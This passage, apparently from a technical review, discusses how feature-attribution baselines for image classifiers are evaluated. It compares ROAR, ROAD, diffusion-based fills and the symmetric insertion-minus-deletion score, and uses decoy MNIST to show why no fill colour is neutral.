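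Kim and colleagues ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, replacing removed pixels with the mean value. When Spectral IG was used to choose half the pixels for removal, a network trained on the resulting images was about 30% accurate, clearly lower than for any other method they tried. This agrees with their ImageNet insertion and deletion results, so it is less likely that distribution shift alone produced those results. They did not use ROAR to compare baselines.

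Computing requirements limit such comparisons. Testing eight baselines at nine levels of removal would mean training 72 new networks, even without repeat runs to measure chance variation. This is feasible on CIFAR-10 because its images are small, but on ImageNet it would require a great deal of computation.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also raises the deeper objection that ROAR may test the wrong network. If two features carry the same information and the original network uses only one, an accurate map leads ROAR to remove that one. The retrained network learns to use the other and is just as accurate, so the correct map scores badly. ROAR therefore favors maps that identify informative features in the data over maps that identify the features the original network uses.

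The choice of fill also still matters after retraining. Replacing pixels with the mean colour doesn't change those that already have it. The new network can also learn from the shape of the removed area. If a map outlines a bird accurately enough, the ablated photograph contains a bird-shaped patch of grey, from which a network could still recognise a bird.

### Filling from the surroundings

ROAD (Rong and colleagues, 2022) is meant to reduce this leak without retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with an estimate based on the surrounding pixels, plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the removed area harder to see. Kim and colleagues scored their ten methods with ROAD twice, removing the lowest-ranked pixels first and then, in a separate run, the highest-ranked first, and subtracted the second result from the first. DiffID is the same kind of difference, so the two columns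 below show roughly the effect of changing the fill. The table covers six of the ten methods with ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with the rank among all ten in brackets.

| Method | DiffID | ROAD |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral IG | 0.342 (1st) | 0.267 (1st) |
| Blur IG | 0.312 (2nd) | 0.252 (2nd) |
| SAMP | 0.288 (3rd) | 0.120 (8th) |
| Guided IG | 0.251 (4th) | 0.176 (3rd) |
| IG² | 0.182 (5th) | 0.142 (7th) |
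| IG, black baseline | 0.159 (8th) | 0.151 (4th) |

The top two keep their places, which is some evidence that their lead is real. The order below them changes a great deal. SAMP drops from third to eighth, and on VGG-16 it does worse than multiplying the gradient by the input. Plain IG rises from eighth to fourth. Repeating ROAD with different random seeds changed its results by 0.003 or less, so randomness in the imputation cannot explain these changes in rank.

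ROAD's fill assumes that a pixel is missing once the part its neighbours cannot predict is gone, much as a blurred baseline does. A pixel removed from the middle of the killer whale's back is filled in almost black, so a map gains little in the test by ranking the back highly, even if the network uses it. In a linear model, the best ranking under such a fill favours pixels that differ from their surroundings. On two of the three networks, Blur IG beat Spectral IG when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first. Kim and colleagues connect this to Blur IG's edge-heavy maps.

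*Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the removed regions with a diffusion model, so that every test image looks plausible. This deals with the out-of-distribution problem more thoroughly than ROAD does, but it is open to the earlier objection about the husky in the snow, that the generative model puts back the evidence the test removed.

### The symmetric score

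Other remedies keep the ordinary fill and combine the two curves. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff found in 2024 that the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the fill. They proposed the symmetric relevance gain, which takes the result of removing the least important pixels first and subtracts the result of removing the most important first. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier measure of the same form, the area between the two removal curves. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023) also reports insertion minus deletion, and DiffID is a similar measure.

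Blücher and colleagues reported that their score made the rankings more consistent. Picard and colleagues dispute this. They computed the score for twelve methods and ten fills, using the same 14,000 explanations, and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's fills, which removed relatively little information. However, Picard and colleagues devised some of the fills they tested, and a user who chooses only among similar, mild fills may well see the stability that Blücher and colleagues saw. Agreement among such fills would not show that their shared ranking is correct.

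The linear model gives a reason to expect the dispute to go against the symmetric score. After $k$ steps, deletion has taken away the contributions $c_i$ of the top $k$ pixels, and insertion has added exactly those contributions to the score of the fill. The two scores therefore always add up to $f(x) + f(m)$, and averaging over all the steps gives

$$\mathrm{Ins} - \mathrm{Del} = f(x) + f(m) - 2\,\mathrm{Del}.$$

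For a given image and fill, the first two terms are the same for every map. The difference therefore ranks maps exactly as deletion does and has the same bias towards the matching baseline. With a black fill on the four pixels, the insertion total minus the deletion total is 6.2 for the black-baseline ranking and −2.2 for the white-baseline ranking. With a white fill, the figures are −1.8 and 5.8.

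Kim and colleagues say that taking the difference between the insertion and deletion scores cancels distributional biases. It does when replacing $k$ pixels lowers the score by an amount that depends only on $k$, because insertion and deletion then contain nearly the same total penalty, and subtraction removes it. But this penalty is the same for all maps, so it never affected their ranking. The harmful distortions depend on which pixels the user replaces, as with the scattered black squares that made a ResNet predict "crossword puzzle", and subtraction does not generally remove them.

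### Why looking at the maps does not settle it

When the tests disagree, the baseline whose map highlights the object best may not be the most accurate. The altered digits in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, known as decoy MNIST, are an example. The brightness of one corner of each image is $255 \times y/9$, where $y$ is the digit, so the corner is black for a 0, dark grey for a 3 and white for a 9. An edge detector looked more convincing than the accurate map, which highlighted the corner.

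Some tests automate the same judgement by comparing maps with boxes drawn around the object. Kim and colleagues include several as a check that does not alter pixels. These tests avoid the problem of choosing a fill for removed pixels, but they depend on the assumption that the network relies on the region the annotators marked.

Another check compares the map of a trained network with that of a network with random weights. If the two look alike, the method may not depend on what the network learned. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also gives a counterexample to this check. It scatters noise over every digit image, and the strength of the noise encodes the class. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate, but its expected-gradients maps looked like those of a random network because the evidence was spread across the whole image. The check is still useful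 on ordinary data, but it cannot rank two baselines that both pass it.

An ablation test can expose the shortcut in decoy MNIST, but even there the result depends on the fill colour. For an image of a 7, a black fill turns the corner into the code for 0, so the score for "7" should fall and the accurate map scores well. For an image of a 0, the corner is already black, so the fill changes nothing and the accurate map appears to have failed. A white fill would reveal the shortcut for the 0 but hide it for a 9. Mid-grey lies between the codes for 4 and 5, so it has the same weakness for those digits. No fill colour is neutral, because every brightness either is the code for a digit or lies between two codes.
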